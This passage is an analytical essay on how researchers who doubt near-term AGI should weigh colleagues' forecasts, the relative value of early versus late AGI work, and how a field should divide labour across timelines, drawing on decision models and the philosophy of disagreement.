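| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and reach good bargains with people who hold other values | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
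| Product | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.043 |

The future after AGI in 2035 is therefore worth about 1.3 times as much as the future after AGI in 2027 by Taylor's figures, and about 1.5 times as much by MacAskill's. Both put 2045 well below 2035. (The note prints 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 product, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.16.)

In her first row, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every rival for 2027, with a 22% risk that a coup would follow. For 2035, she lowers these figures to 55% and 10%, so the risk of extreme concentration of power through the United States falls from about 19% to 5.5%. But she also raises China's chance of a decisive advantage from 10% to 30%, and thinks extreme concentration would follow about half the time. The risk through China therefore rises from 5% to 15%, which cancels most of the reduction.

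The two lower rows account for most of the 30 to 50% difference between 2027 and 2035. The first two rows together raise the value by only about 4% in Taylor's estimate and 6% in MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers in the lower rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is "particularly un-confident" about the last one. They had originally expected later dates to look better throughout, and changed their minds largely because of China's growing influence. They say that if they had made the estimates on a different day, 2027 could easily have ranked highest.

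*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also finds that a later date has drawbacks. A delay gives people more time to work on alignment, but it exposes humanity for longer to other dangers, such as synthetic biology, that a superintelligence might remove. Whether a delay is good overall then depends on how large the AI risk is compared with the others. Taylor and MacAskill include this effect in their second row, where it makes little difference.

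If their estimates are right, a person who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point with AGI in 2035 would need to cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points with AGI in 2027 for the earlier date to offer more leverage. This threshold is low compared with the k of 15 from Cotton-Barratt's first model, and it doesn't account for how probable each date is.

If the payoffs in the running example measured only reductions in takeover risk, and a future after late AGI were worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as one after early AGI, the late column should be multiplied by that factor. The break-even would then rise from 25% to between 30% and 34%, and neither researcher would change their choice. This correction is too large for the doubtful researcher, who puts a lot of their probability around 2045 or later. Taylor's value for 2045 is lower than her value for 2027, and MacAskill's is nearly the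 same. With those figures, the break-even would be between about 20% and 25%, still above the doubtful researcher's 15%.

Work that improves a future without takeover may achieve more if AGI comes later. Taylor and MacAskill think takeover is less likely in that case, because more people will have worked on preventing it and progress will probably be slower once AI does the research. Improvements to the future are then more likely to matter. Taylor and MacAskill are unsure whether people could also achieve larger improvements if AGI comes later, and tentatively advise those who do this work to focus on AGI arrival dates such as 2045. Greenblatt calls this the counterargument he is most sympathetic to. He doubts that a large share of effort should go to such work or that its leverage is higher if AGI is late, but he is very uncertain.

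### Researchers, funders and students

If AGI arrives later, people also have more time to gather resources. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. This is one of the few figures in the debate based on past data. Eight years of such growth would multiply resources by 2 to 6. Researchers would also have learned more about which work is worth doing.

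The same growth makes each contribution to the late problem a smaller share of the total work. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption about difficulty, the value of a contribution depends on the proportion by which it increases that total. A donor whose savings double while the field also doubles therefore gains nothing by waiting. Waiting is better if the donor's money grows faster than the field, or if there will be much better things to spend it on later.

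Taylor and MacAskill advise funders and researchers differently. If AGI comes in 2027, skilled people would be scarcer than money. Nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in time, because new projects need staff and new staff need training. If AGI comes later and progress is slower, funders might be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI systems to do research while people can still control them. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise funders who want to prevent AI takeover to concentrate on dates nearer 2035. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should focus on earlier dates.

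Funders may still have reason to spend before the 2030s. Cook and Corlouer calculated how quickly a single funder should spend to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. If safety was hard to achieve, the best rate was about 35% of the fund each year up to 2030 for a median AGI date of 2030, and about 5 to 7% a year for a median of 2050. They estimated that actual spending in 2022 was no more than 3%. One reason to spend early was that influence over AI developers would become more expensive as others competed for it. The inputs, including how quickly returns diminish, were again the authors' guesses.

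Students have the most to gain from AGI arriving late, since they would have time to acquire skills and reach senior posts. The people who recruit and teach them are in a similar position. Outreach to school and university students and support for politicians in junior offices are both worth much less if AGI comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035.

The doubtful researcher is already trained and could start on the tests next month, so k is probably higher for them than for a student or a donor. That is a reason to take the colleague's request seriously, but k would still have to be large enough to make up for a credence of only 15%.

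### Work that takes years to pay off

Ord had already considered which work to do first in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Ord recommended that people spend more of the following decade on choosing a direction, improving their own abilities and helping the field to grow. That decade is over, but he still thinks people underrate slow work. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord lists kinds of work that can pay off handsomely, though only after some years:

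- founding a research field, an organisation or a company
- building a movement
- writing a book
- doing foundational research
- completing a PhD or making a major career change
- rising through a large organisation or government
- training promising students

Most of these would achieve less than a quicker option if only the next three years counted. Over longer periods, some can grow to achieve far more than one person could. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away part of their income. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that it has done thousands of times as much good as he would have done by donating alone. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. Hundreds of people now work in the field.

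In his interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord grants that work aimed at early AGI is more concrete and more neglected, and that it addresses the period when society is least prepared. But a slow project with 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for the 20 to 50% of its value it might lose to the risk of finishing too late.

Ord also thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AGI made years of their work obsolete. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt worried instead that people would avoid preparing for early AI because they would probably look silly when it didn't come. The prospect of regret can discourage either kind of work without changing its expected value.

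The doubtful researcher's theory of how learning systems acquire goals is foundational research, so it belongs on Ord's list. If it would yield 10 units in the late case instead of 2, the break-even would rise from 25% to 75%, and even the colleague should prefer it to the tests. But Ord chose his examples after they had succeeded, and most new organisations and theories never have nearly as much influence as Giving What We Can. If a theory has a one in five chance of yielding 10 units and otherwise yields nothing, its expected yield is 2, the same payoff already assumed in the example.

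## Deciding how much weight to give a colleague's forecast

The doubtful researcher's 15% and the colleague's 50% are inside views, so neither researcher has yet adjusted for the other's forecast. If the doubtful researcher moves a third of the way towards the colleague after comparing forecasts, their credence rises to about 27%. That is above the break-even of 25%, so they should leave the theory of goals for the tests. They could make this adjustment even if none of the colleague's arguments convinced them.

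### What two people learn from each other's numbers

The classic argument for moving toward a colleague's forecast comes from game theory. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the probability someone starts from before seeing the evidence. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If two people trust each other, telling each other their probabilities makes those probabilities common knowledge.

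Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias. Two people regard every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they share these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

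A forecast can also be an ambiguous summary of someone's evidence. If one person tosses the coin four times and gets three heads, while the other gets one head in four, their numbers are again 2/3 and 1/3. Someone who hears "2/3" can't tell whether it is based on one toss or four, and may reasonably give more weight to their own tosses at first. Aumann's theorem implies that the two people's numbers will still end up equal if they keep announcing and revising them.

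The announcements are essential, as we can see by turning another of Aumann's examples into a card game. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and two players estimate the chance that it is a 1 or a 4. The first player learns whether the card is in the lower or upper pair, and the second learns only whether it is the 4. Both know what the other is told about. If the card is a 1, the first player's estimate is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but they still differ. If the second player announces 1/3, the first learns that the card is not the 4. Had the first player been told the card was in the upper pair, their estimate would now drop to zero. So when the first player repeats 1/2, the second can rule out the 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

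The two researchers have told each other their forecasts, so they may well have common knowledge of them. They are less likely to have common priors. One may start by thinking that AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any given decade, and the other by thinking that it is much more likely to arrive in a decade of surprising progress than in most others. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people's probabilities should differ only because their information does. Either Harsanyi is right and one researcher's prior is a mistake, or Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, adds that assuming common priors means assuming that both people would agree if they had the same evidence. The theorem therefore has no bearing on two people who have read the same papers and still disagree.

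### Whether equals should split the difference

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they know the evidence equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45, and in past disagreements each has been right about half the time. Christensen thinks both should consider the two answers about equally likely. Similarly, if two weather forecasters with the same data and equally good records put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, both should end up close to 50%.

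Christensen's rule is to judge who has probably made the mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute. The friend who calculated a $43 share of the bill can't use that answer to show that the other friend is wrong. If the other friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first could dismiss that answer, because checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic.

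Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends what he calls the equal weight view with an example. Two friends judge a long series of close horse races and never find out who won. Suppose that one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed. After enough disagreements, that friend could conclude that they were a much better judge than the other, with no evidence except the disagreements themselves. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that neither friend should favour their own verdict.

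On his definition, when you disagree with a friend, your probability of being right should be what you would have estimated for a disagreement of this kind before thinking the question through. If you would have said 80%, because your friend can't think straight in hot weather and today is hot, then 80% is correct. So he does not mean that people should always average their credences.

Under this definition, the doubtful researcher may have a reason to stay near 15%. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't count Beth as a peer on it. Beliefs about AGI are connected in a similar way. The two researchers probably also disagree about whether language models can learn as people do and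 how far AI can speed up AI research. If the doubtful researcher thinks the colleague is wrong about all of these, Elga's view does not require them to move their forecast halfway to the colleague's.

Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss everyone who consistently disagrees with them. A fairer test is to check past forecasts on related questions whose answers are now known, such as how capable AI would be by now.

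### The case for trusting one's own reading

Kelly argued in 2006 that a person who has examined the evidence carefully may keep their view even when a peer rejects it. The two were equals before they disagreed, but at least one of them has now misread the evidence. If the evidence supports 15%, the doubtful researcher has read it correctly, and on Kelly's account the colleague's mistake doesn't make it unreasonable to keep that estimate. Kelly also worried about double counting, though he did not consider this argument decisive. An insurer charges teenagers more because they are more reckless on average, but if it could observe how a particular teenager drives, it would have no further reason to consider age. Likewise, the colleague's conclusion may add nothing once the doubtful researcher has weighed everything it rests on.

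Christensen replies that a person can't tell from the inside whether they are the one who got it right. If 17 experts in mental arithmetic all say $45, a diner who remains just as confident of $43 is irrational, even if $43 turns out to be correct.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, moved some way towards this position. He describes a mathematician who finds a correct proof and shows it separately to several colleagues, who all declare it unsound. Kelly now thinks the mathematician should become less confident. But he still rejects the equal weight view, because it makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have formed opinions. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 30%, and two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, they reach 80%, which the equal weight view would count as reasonable although neither had a good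 reason for it. Kelly's alternative is the "total evidence view", in which a reasonable credence depends on both the evidence and what people have concluded from it.

Kelly's later view is more plausible than his earlier one, but it is hard for the doubtful researcher to apply. How far they should move depends partly on who has interpreted the evidence better, which is what they and the colleague dispute. Equal weight has a different problem, which Weatherson points out. Good philosophers reject it, so by their own rule its supporters should hold it less firmly. Christensen accepts that he should become less confident of his own paper's conclusions if half of his peers remained unconvinced and were as likely to be right as he was.

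Both Christensen and Kelly (in his later work) would usually want a researcher who doubts near-term AGI to move at least somewhat toward a colleague's forecast. Whether this changes the researcher's choice of project depends on how far they move.

### Combining 15% and 50%

The simplest way to pool credences of 15% and 50% is to average them, which gives 32.5%. Another way is to take the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 15% corresponds to odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and 50% to odds of 1. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, here 0.42, which converts back to a probability of 0.42/1.42, or about 30%.

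Either method can also give the colleague more or less than half the weight:

| Weight on the colleague | Average of credences | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15% |
| One quarter | 24% | 21% |
| One third | 27% | 24% |
| One half | 32.5% | 30% |
| Two thirds | 38% | 36% |

The doubtful researcher reaches the 25% break-even by giving the colleague's forecast 29% of the weight under averaging, or 37% under the odds method. If both people give the two forecasts equal weight, the colleague should still prefer the tests, and the doubtful researcher should too. If the break-even were 31%, equal weight would still favour the tests under averaging, but it would favour the theory under the odds method.

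No method of pooling forecasts is obviously correct. In *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, Jehle and Fitelson (2009) found that several natural ways of making "equal weight" precise are untenable. One difficulty is that the result can depend on whether researchers average their forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a new finding is three times as likely if AGI is coming early as if it isn't. If the researchers average first and then update, they arrive at 59%. If each updates first, their forecasts become 35% and 75%, which average to 55%. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) traces two problems in Elga's framework to this kind of dependence on order.

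The geometric mean of odds gives 56% in either order, but it lets one very confident person dominate the group. If a third person gives early AGI a 0.1% chance, the average of the three credences is 22%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 5%.

A third opinion can reverse the choice of project even if it is not extreme. Adding a forecast of 10% lowers the average to 25%, exactly the break-even point, and lowers the odds method's result to 21%. The doubtful researcher therefore needs a reason, beyond a colleague's request for help, to include that colleague's forecast and leave others out.

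### Independence, selection and incentives

Elga accepts that if 99 peers have each assessed a question independently and agree, their answer should far outweigh one's own. But opinions about AGI are often not independent. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of near-term AGI at 15% and three colleagues put it at 50%. If the colleagues each worked it out alone, averaging all four credences gives 41%. If all three took their figure from the same well-known forecaster, they count as one extra opinion, and the average is 32.5%. To avoid similar double counting, the researcher should keep reporting 15% when asked for their inside view. If they averaged their view with one colleague's and reported 32.5%, anyone who polled them both would count that colleague's opinion one and a half times.

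Selection can make a belief look more persuasive than it is. Suppose 1,000 people hear the arguments for early AGI and 100 find them convincing. If half of those 100 and one in twenty of the other 900 go into AI safety, the field will have 50 believers and 45 doubters. A majority of the field will then hold a view that 90% of those who heard the arguments did not find convincing. The doubtful researcher's colleagues were probably selected in a similar way, so the number of them who expect AGI soon is weaker evidence than it appears.

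Incentives are another reason to discount some forecasts. A company that needs investors' money gains by saying that AGI is near. Investors lose money if the forecast is wrong, so their willingness to invest is some evidence for it, but many of them understand the technology poorly, and bubbles are common. The colleague may have smaller incentives of the same kind if their job and friendships depend on AGI being close. Christensen's rule allows this reason for doubt because it doesn't assume an answer to the disputed question. His example is parents who overrate their children's violin playing. But the doubtful researcher must discount their own opinion too, because they have spent years on a theory that would lose much of its value if AGI came early.

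Unpublished evidence is the strongest reason to defer. The colleague may have used an unreleased model, for example. Even in 2006, Kelly accepted that people should defer to someone who has relevant evidence that they lack. If the colleague can't describe the model, they can still say how much using it changed their credence. If their credence rose from 45% to 50%, their odds increased by a factor of about 1.2, and applying the same factor would move the doubtful researcher only from 15% to 18%. If it rose from 25% to 50%, the factor is 3, which would move the researcher from 15% to 35%. That would be enough to justify changing projects, even if the researcher gave no weight to the colleague's judgment of the public evidence.

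### Why the number of believers proves little

In a forum debate about near-term AGI, one sceptic objected that appeals to what other thoughtful people believe would justify far too many beliefs. About 1.2 billion people are Hindus, including many more professors and scientists than believe in near-term AGI. If the existence of intelligent believers obliges a doubter to give AGI at least a 1% chance within a decade, it should apparently also oblige them to give Hindu metaphysics at least 1%. The sceptic did think that laypeople should defer to climate scientists, because they are an expert community that uses scientific methods. On this view, AGI forecasters have no comparable expertise, and nobody can test their claims in the same way.

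The person who replied pointed out that AGI, unlike supernatural claims, does not conflict with a scientific picture of the world. Some of the most distinguished scientists in the field, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, take the possibility seriously, and technically accomplished companies are spending huge sums trying to build it. The person also conceded that it is not obvious how much predictions of near-term AGI rest on real expertise.

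The objection defeats any argument that relies only on how many people hold a belief. Kelly explained why in a 2010 paper by comparing other people's beliefs to litmus paper. A chemist treats red litmus as evidence of acid because the colour reliably goes with acidity, and other people's beliefs are evidence only if they are similarly reliable. A billion people's agreement adds little support to a claim if they would believe it whether or not it were true. The beliefs of someone who has studied AI closely may be a better indicator of its future, but being called an expert doesn't guarantee this. In October 2023, a survey asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task a human can, and when they would be able to do every occupation. The median answers were 2047 and 2116, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

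### How recent AI forecasts turned out

If expertise is hard to judge from credentials, the doubtful researcher can look at past forecasts. Todd compared predictions by several groups with the eighteen months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated progress, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

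| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
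| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress on both tests than most people did. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for company hype. He now thinks he underestimated the rate of progress. He says this was partly because he was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the scale of the tests. When progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating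 it as more like going from 10% to 12%.

These results favour the colleague to some extent. They also weaken the case for ignoring people with a financial interest, since company leaders, who had the most to gain from exaggeration, were more accurate than superforecasters. Still, the evidence is weaker than the number of misses suggests. Most of the forecasts depended on the same trend, so anyone who misjudged it would have been wrong on several questions. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will also look accurate whenever progress is rapid. Most of the comparisons are between a single best guess and the outcome, which shows whether people expected progress to be too slow but not whether their probabilities were well judged. Todd also describes some of his own forecasts as informal or rushed. Of his panel forecasts, three fell within his range and two were much too slow.

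### From benchmark forecasts to AGI

A colleague's good record of forecasting scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, is only partial evidence of good judgment about AGI. To forecast AGI from test scores, a person must predict the scores and also judge what they imply about everything else a capable human does. Two people could agree about every score in 2028, and one could still put the chance of AGI by 2031 at 15% while the other put it at 50%.

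Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment in the same eighteen months, even though many of them badly underestimated AI's abilities. Someone who had guessed the test scores correctly and inferred that mass unemployment would follow would have been wrong. But some apparent gaps between tests and real ability turned out to be small. Todd had expected new mathematics to be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers, and had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027.

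It also takes years to test a forecast of AGI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave it a 1% chance by 2030, and that forecast can't be scored yet. Even the outcome at the end of 2031 will be too little evidence to establish which of the two researchers was the better judge. If AGI has arrived by then, the colleague will have given that outcome 3.3 times as much probability as the doubtful researcher did; if it hasn't, the doubtful researcher will have given that outcome 1.7 times as much as the colleague did. They could learn more, and sooner, if each wrote down a dozen forecasts for 2027 on varied questions, such as test scores, research done without human help and jobs lost. The doubtful researcher would then have a better basis for choosing a weight, but one of the five years would have passed.

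## Working on a premise one doubts, and dividing work across a field

If the doubtful researcher defers to the colleague, their credence in early AGI may rise above the 25% break-even, but on their own reasoning alone they would still put it at only 15%. They would then be working on tests that matter most in a case they privately consider unlikely. The early project's payoff of 4 units assumes they would write those tests as well as someone who finds the arguments for early AGI convincing.

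### Accepting a premise without believing it

People can decide to plan for AGI arriving by 2031 even though they can't simply decide to believe that it will. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen examined this difference in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). On his account, someone who believes a claim tends to feel that it is true whenever the subject comes up, and can't choose whether to feel it. Acceptance is a policy that a person can adopt whether or not the claim feels true. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, gives the example of a lawyer who thinks her client is guilty. She accepts his innocence as a premise in the courtroom and can drop it at brunch with friends.

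Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, report an objection to Cohen's account of belief. Leslie Stevenson pointed out that a person can feel that their spouse is in the house while knowing that the spouse is dead. Such feelings don't look like beliefs. But whatever the correct theory of belief is, the doubtful researcher only needs to be able to plan on a premise they think is probably false, as the lawyer does.

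Cohen also held that belief comes in degrees while acceptance is all or nothing. The doubtful researcher can give early AGI a 15% chance, but a work plan either requires the tests to be ready by 2029 or it doesn't. People who accept a premise should accept what follows from it. A researcher who takes on the tests because AGI may arrive in 2029, but designs them at the pace of a doctoral thesis, has not really accepted the date.

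### Pursuing ideas that are probably wrong

Scientists often work on ideas they don't believe. The philosopher Larry Laudan called this stage the "context of pursuit" and proposed a rule for it in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Under the rule, which von Eckardt (1990) summarises in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, it is rational to pursue a research tradition that is making faster progress in solving problems than any of its rivals. A young tradition can therefore be worth working on before there is good reason to believe it. Von Eckardt criticises the rule, and *Rationally warranted promise* lists other criteria that philosophers have proposed, such as an idea's fertility.

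Under Laudan's rule, the doubtful researcher could keep their forecast at 15% and still join the colleague, because research on tests for dangerous behaviour is advancing quickly. But how quickly a field solves its problems is a poor guide to how useful the solutions will be if AGI comes late.

Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* starts with a case closer to the doubtful researcher's. Ellie, an entomologist, studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and she agrees that this is more likely. But hardly anyone is working on the alternative theory, that the moths use the colours to signal to each other, so she takes it up. She defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside work she admits she doesn't believe it.

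Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement and thinks it is rational. A researcher may endorse an improbable theory as long as they don't know it to be false and their commitment helps the field find the truth. Fleisher contrasts endorsement with belief, using the example of an atheist scientist who can get a grant only by coming to believe in God. It would be irrational for the scientist to believe in God for the sake of the discoveries the grant would fund, but it might be rational to endorse the claim that God exists.

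Endorsement only partly fits the doubtful researcher. Ellie's experiments will help show whether her theory is true, and Fleisher wants researchers like her to keep defending their theories against strong objections, because objections sometimes turn out to be misleading. But tests of this year's models would provide little evidence about when AGI will arrive. A doubtful researcher who publicly defended 2029 as the date would mislead anyone counting how many researchers believe it, without helping to settle when AGI will arrive.

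### How doubt affects the work

A person can be entitled to work on a premise they doubt and still do the work badly. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah turned down an offer from Kokotajlo to exchange labour. Shah was "very pessimistic" about his ability to do research that didn't excite him on his own view of the field. He estimated that he would have 10 to 100 times less impact, with a 50% chance that the true figure fell within that range. He was similarly pessimistic about how well Kokotajlo would do on broad topics that Shah chose, and thought the problem applied to anyone who didn't share most of his views. Kokotajlo agreed with this criticism.

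A tenfold loss would reduce the early project's payoffs from 4 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.1. The theory yields more in both cases, with 1 unit if AGI is early and 2 if it is late. The doubtful researcher should then keep working on the theory, even if they became certain that AGI would arrive by 2031.

Much smaller losses can also change the choice. If the researcher keeps a fraction f of their usual effectiveness, the tests are the better project only when

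f × (4p + 1 − p) > p + 2 × (1 − p)

where p is again the credence in early AGI. This sets a limit on how much effectiveness the researcher can afford to lose:

| Credence in early AGI | Largest loss at which the tests are still at least as good |
|---|---|
| 15% | None: the theory is already better |
| 27%, after moving a third of the way to the colleague | 4% |
| 32.5%, after moving halfway | 15% |
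| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 75% |

A doubtful researcher who defers to a colleague raises their credence in near-term AGI, but their view of which experiments look promising stays the same. Moving halfway to the colleague's forecast would give them a reason to switch to work that assumes near-term AGI, but not if switching made them more than 15% less effective. Someone persuaded by the arguments could have the same credence and switch without losing any effectiveness.

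Shah's estimate is one researcher's guess about himself, made in a forum comment. It was mainly about research priorities, and he expected the loss even if the person choosing his projects shared his timelines. Kokotajlo had thought that both of them held timelines close to Ajeya Cotra's, and was surprised that Shah considered their beliefs so different. The doubtful researcher may instead think AGI by 2031 improbable but agree with the colleague about which tests people would need if it came. In that case I would expect a loss far smaller than tenfold.

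Doubt can also reduce motivation. Another person who replied to Kokotajlo had worked as a deep learning engineer to earn money for animal welfare. They thought technical AI safety might be more interesting day to day than their current plans, but less motivating in the long run because they were sceptical of it.

Soter's account of acceptance helps explain which work suffers most. Beliefs guide decisions automatically. To accept something else, a person has to notice when a belief is about to guide them, block it, and reason from the accepted premise instead. This is easy in a narrow setting. Someone who accepts that an unpunctual friend will be on time for lunch can turn up early and make no other plans. It is much harder for a parent who suspects a child of lying but decides to accept the child's story in every part of their life together.

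Soter draws on research showing that suppressing emotions takes effort and interferes with other demanding tasks. This is an argument by analogy, since those experiments didn't involve scientists working on premises they doubted. If the analogy holds, a researcher who doubts near-term AGI will tend to slip back into planning for late AGI when tired or absorbed in a hard problem.

Researchers who doubt the premise would have few occasions to fall back on their own view if a colleague gave them a clear specification, such as a list of tasks to run on each new model and a rule for scoring the results. They would accept the premise once, when they took the job, and the rest would be engineering. They would have more occasions if they also had to decide which dangerous abilities to test for, which odd result to follow up and when to abandon an approach, because each decision depends on what they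 expect AI to be like in 2029.

Small disadvantages could add up over many such decisions. Suppose the researcher's doubt reduces the project's remaining value by 20% at each decision. The project keeps 80% of its value after one decision but only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, after ten, which is close to the lower end of Shah's range. The doubtful researcher can therefore help most safely with work that the colleague has already specified. That is also the work that other people or AI systems can most easily do instead, so the researcher's help may be worth less than the 4 units in the table.

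Working on a premise for years may also change what a person believes. Soter notes that people who accept a claim for a long time will look for different evidence and may unintentionally change their beliefs. If the doubtful researcher's forecast rises from 15% to 30% after two years on the tests, some of the increase may come from what they read for the job.

### How many doubters should act on the belief

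So far the doubtful researcher has chosen without considering what others work on. Fleisher describes what can go wrong when everyone does this. Suppose theory A has an 80% chance of being true and theory B has a 20% chance. If all researchers pick the more probable theory, nobody works on B, and the field has no developed alternative if A is false.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) addresses a conflict that Thomas Kuhn had raised in the 1970s, between what is rational for each scientist and what is rational for science as a whole. Its solution depends on diminishing returns. The fiftieth researcher on a project usually adds less than the fifth, so at some point a newcomer does more good on the less promising project.

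Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He describes each project by a function s(n), the probability that it succeeds with n researchers. One more researcher contributes

s(n + 1) − s(n)

The field does best if each newcomer joins the project where their work would make the largest difference. Strevens argues that science already encourages this through the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. An ambitious scientist has little chance of being first on a crowded project and may do better on a neglected one. Fleisher replies that researchers shouldn't need ambition to make the right choice, and can value their own marginal contribution directly. AI safety researchers may have to do this, because it is hard to give anyone credit for preventing a disaster.

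The same reasoning applies to early and late AGI. Imagine a field of 100 researchers who all put the chance of early AGI at 15%. In the payoff table, each researcher yields at least 1 unit whichever project they choose and whenever AGI arrives. The tests yield 3 more units if AGI is early, and the theory yields 1 more if it is late. Suppose these extra yields grow with the square root of the number of researchers, so that four times as many people achieve twice as much. If n of the 100 work on early AGI, the expected extra yield is

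0.15 × 3 × √n + 0.85 × 1 × √(100 − n)

If nobody works on early AGI, the total is 8.5. The first person to switch adds 0.45 and takes away only about 0.04 from the work on late AGI. Each later switch adds less and takes away more. The twenty-second switch is the last to raise the total, and only slightly. With 22 people on early AGI, the total is about 9.6, 13% more than if everyone had stayed with late AGI.

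All 100 think early AGI improbable, yet 22 of them should work as if it were coming. With the same payoffs and returns, the best number rises quickly with the credence they share:

| Shared credence in early AGI | Researchers out of 100 who should work on it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 15% | 22 |
| 20% | 36 |
| 25% | 50 |
| 50% | 90 |

A doubtful researcher in this field needs to know how many people already work on early AGI. If ten convinced colleagues do, twelve doubters should join them, but if thirty do, no doubters should. The convinced colleagues would still ask for help either way, because at a credence of 50% they would want 90 people on the work. A doubter could therefore be right to refuse even if the colleagues were sincere in saying that the work was understaffed.

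The 3 and the 1 here are what the first researcher on each project would add. If the doubtful researcher estimated the payoffs in the table by asking what one more person could add to the existing work, those payoffs already account for crowding, and the researcher shouldn't subtract for it again. The figure of 22 is also correct only if doubters work as well on the tests as on the theory. If they don't, fewer should switch, starting with those who would lose the least by switching.

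The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each doubling of the workforce added the same amount, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of a problem of unknown difficulty, the best number would be 35. If returns didn't diminish at all, it would be zero. And if a project achieved nothing until it had a team of ten, a doubter who joined it alone would waste their time.

A more general objection is that Kitcher's and Strevens's models assume scientists know how many people work on each project and how its chances of success depend on that number. On a project page also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two of the models' key assumptions and got qualitatively different behaviour. They concluded that the models don't show that the priority rule produces the best division of labour. This is a serious problem for treating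 22 as a target, but less of a problem for the claim that a field should usually avoid putting everyone on one project, which follows from diminishing returns.

### Who should work on which timeline

The 100-researcher example makes Ord's distinction between hedging against early AGI and betting on it fairly precise. Assigning 22 researchers to early AGI when its probability is 15% is hedging, because the field achieves more by giving that case more than a proportional share of researchers. Assigning 60 would be a bet that only a field with a higher credence should make.

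Ord isn't sure whether people who work on AI risk have gone as far as betting, since it is hard to know everything they are working on, but he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. Pleas are weak evidence of how people spend their time, and they may be most common where few people have answered them. Delaney suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes to each timeline. Without such a count, a doubtful researcher can at least ask who else is writing tests for dangerous behaviour and who would continue the theory of goals if they left.

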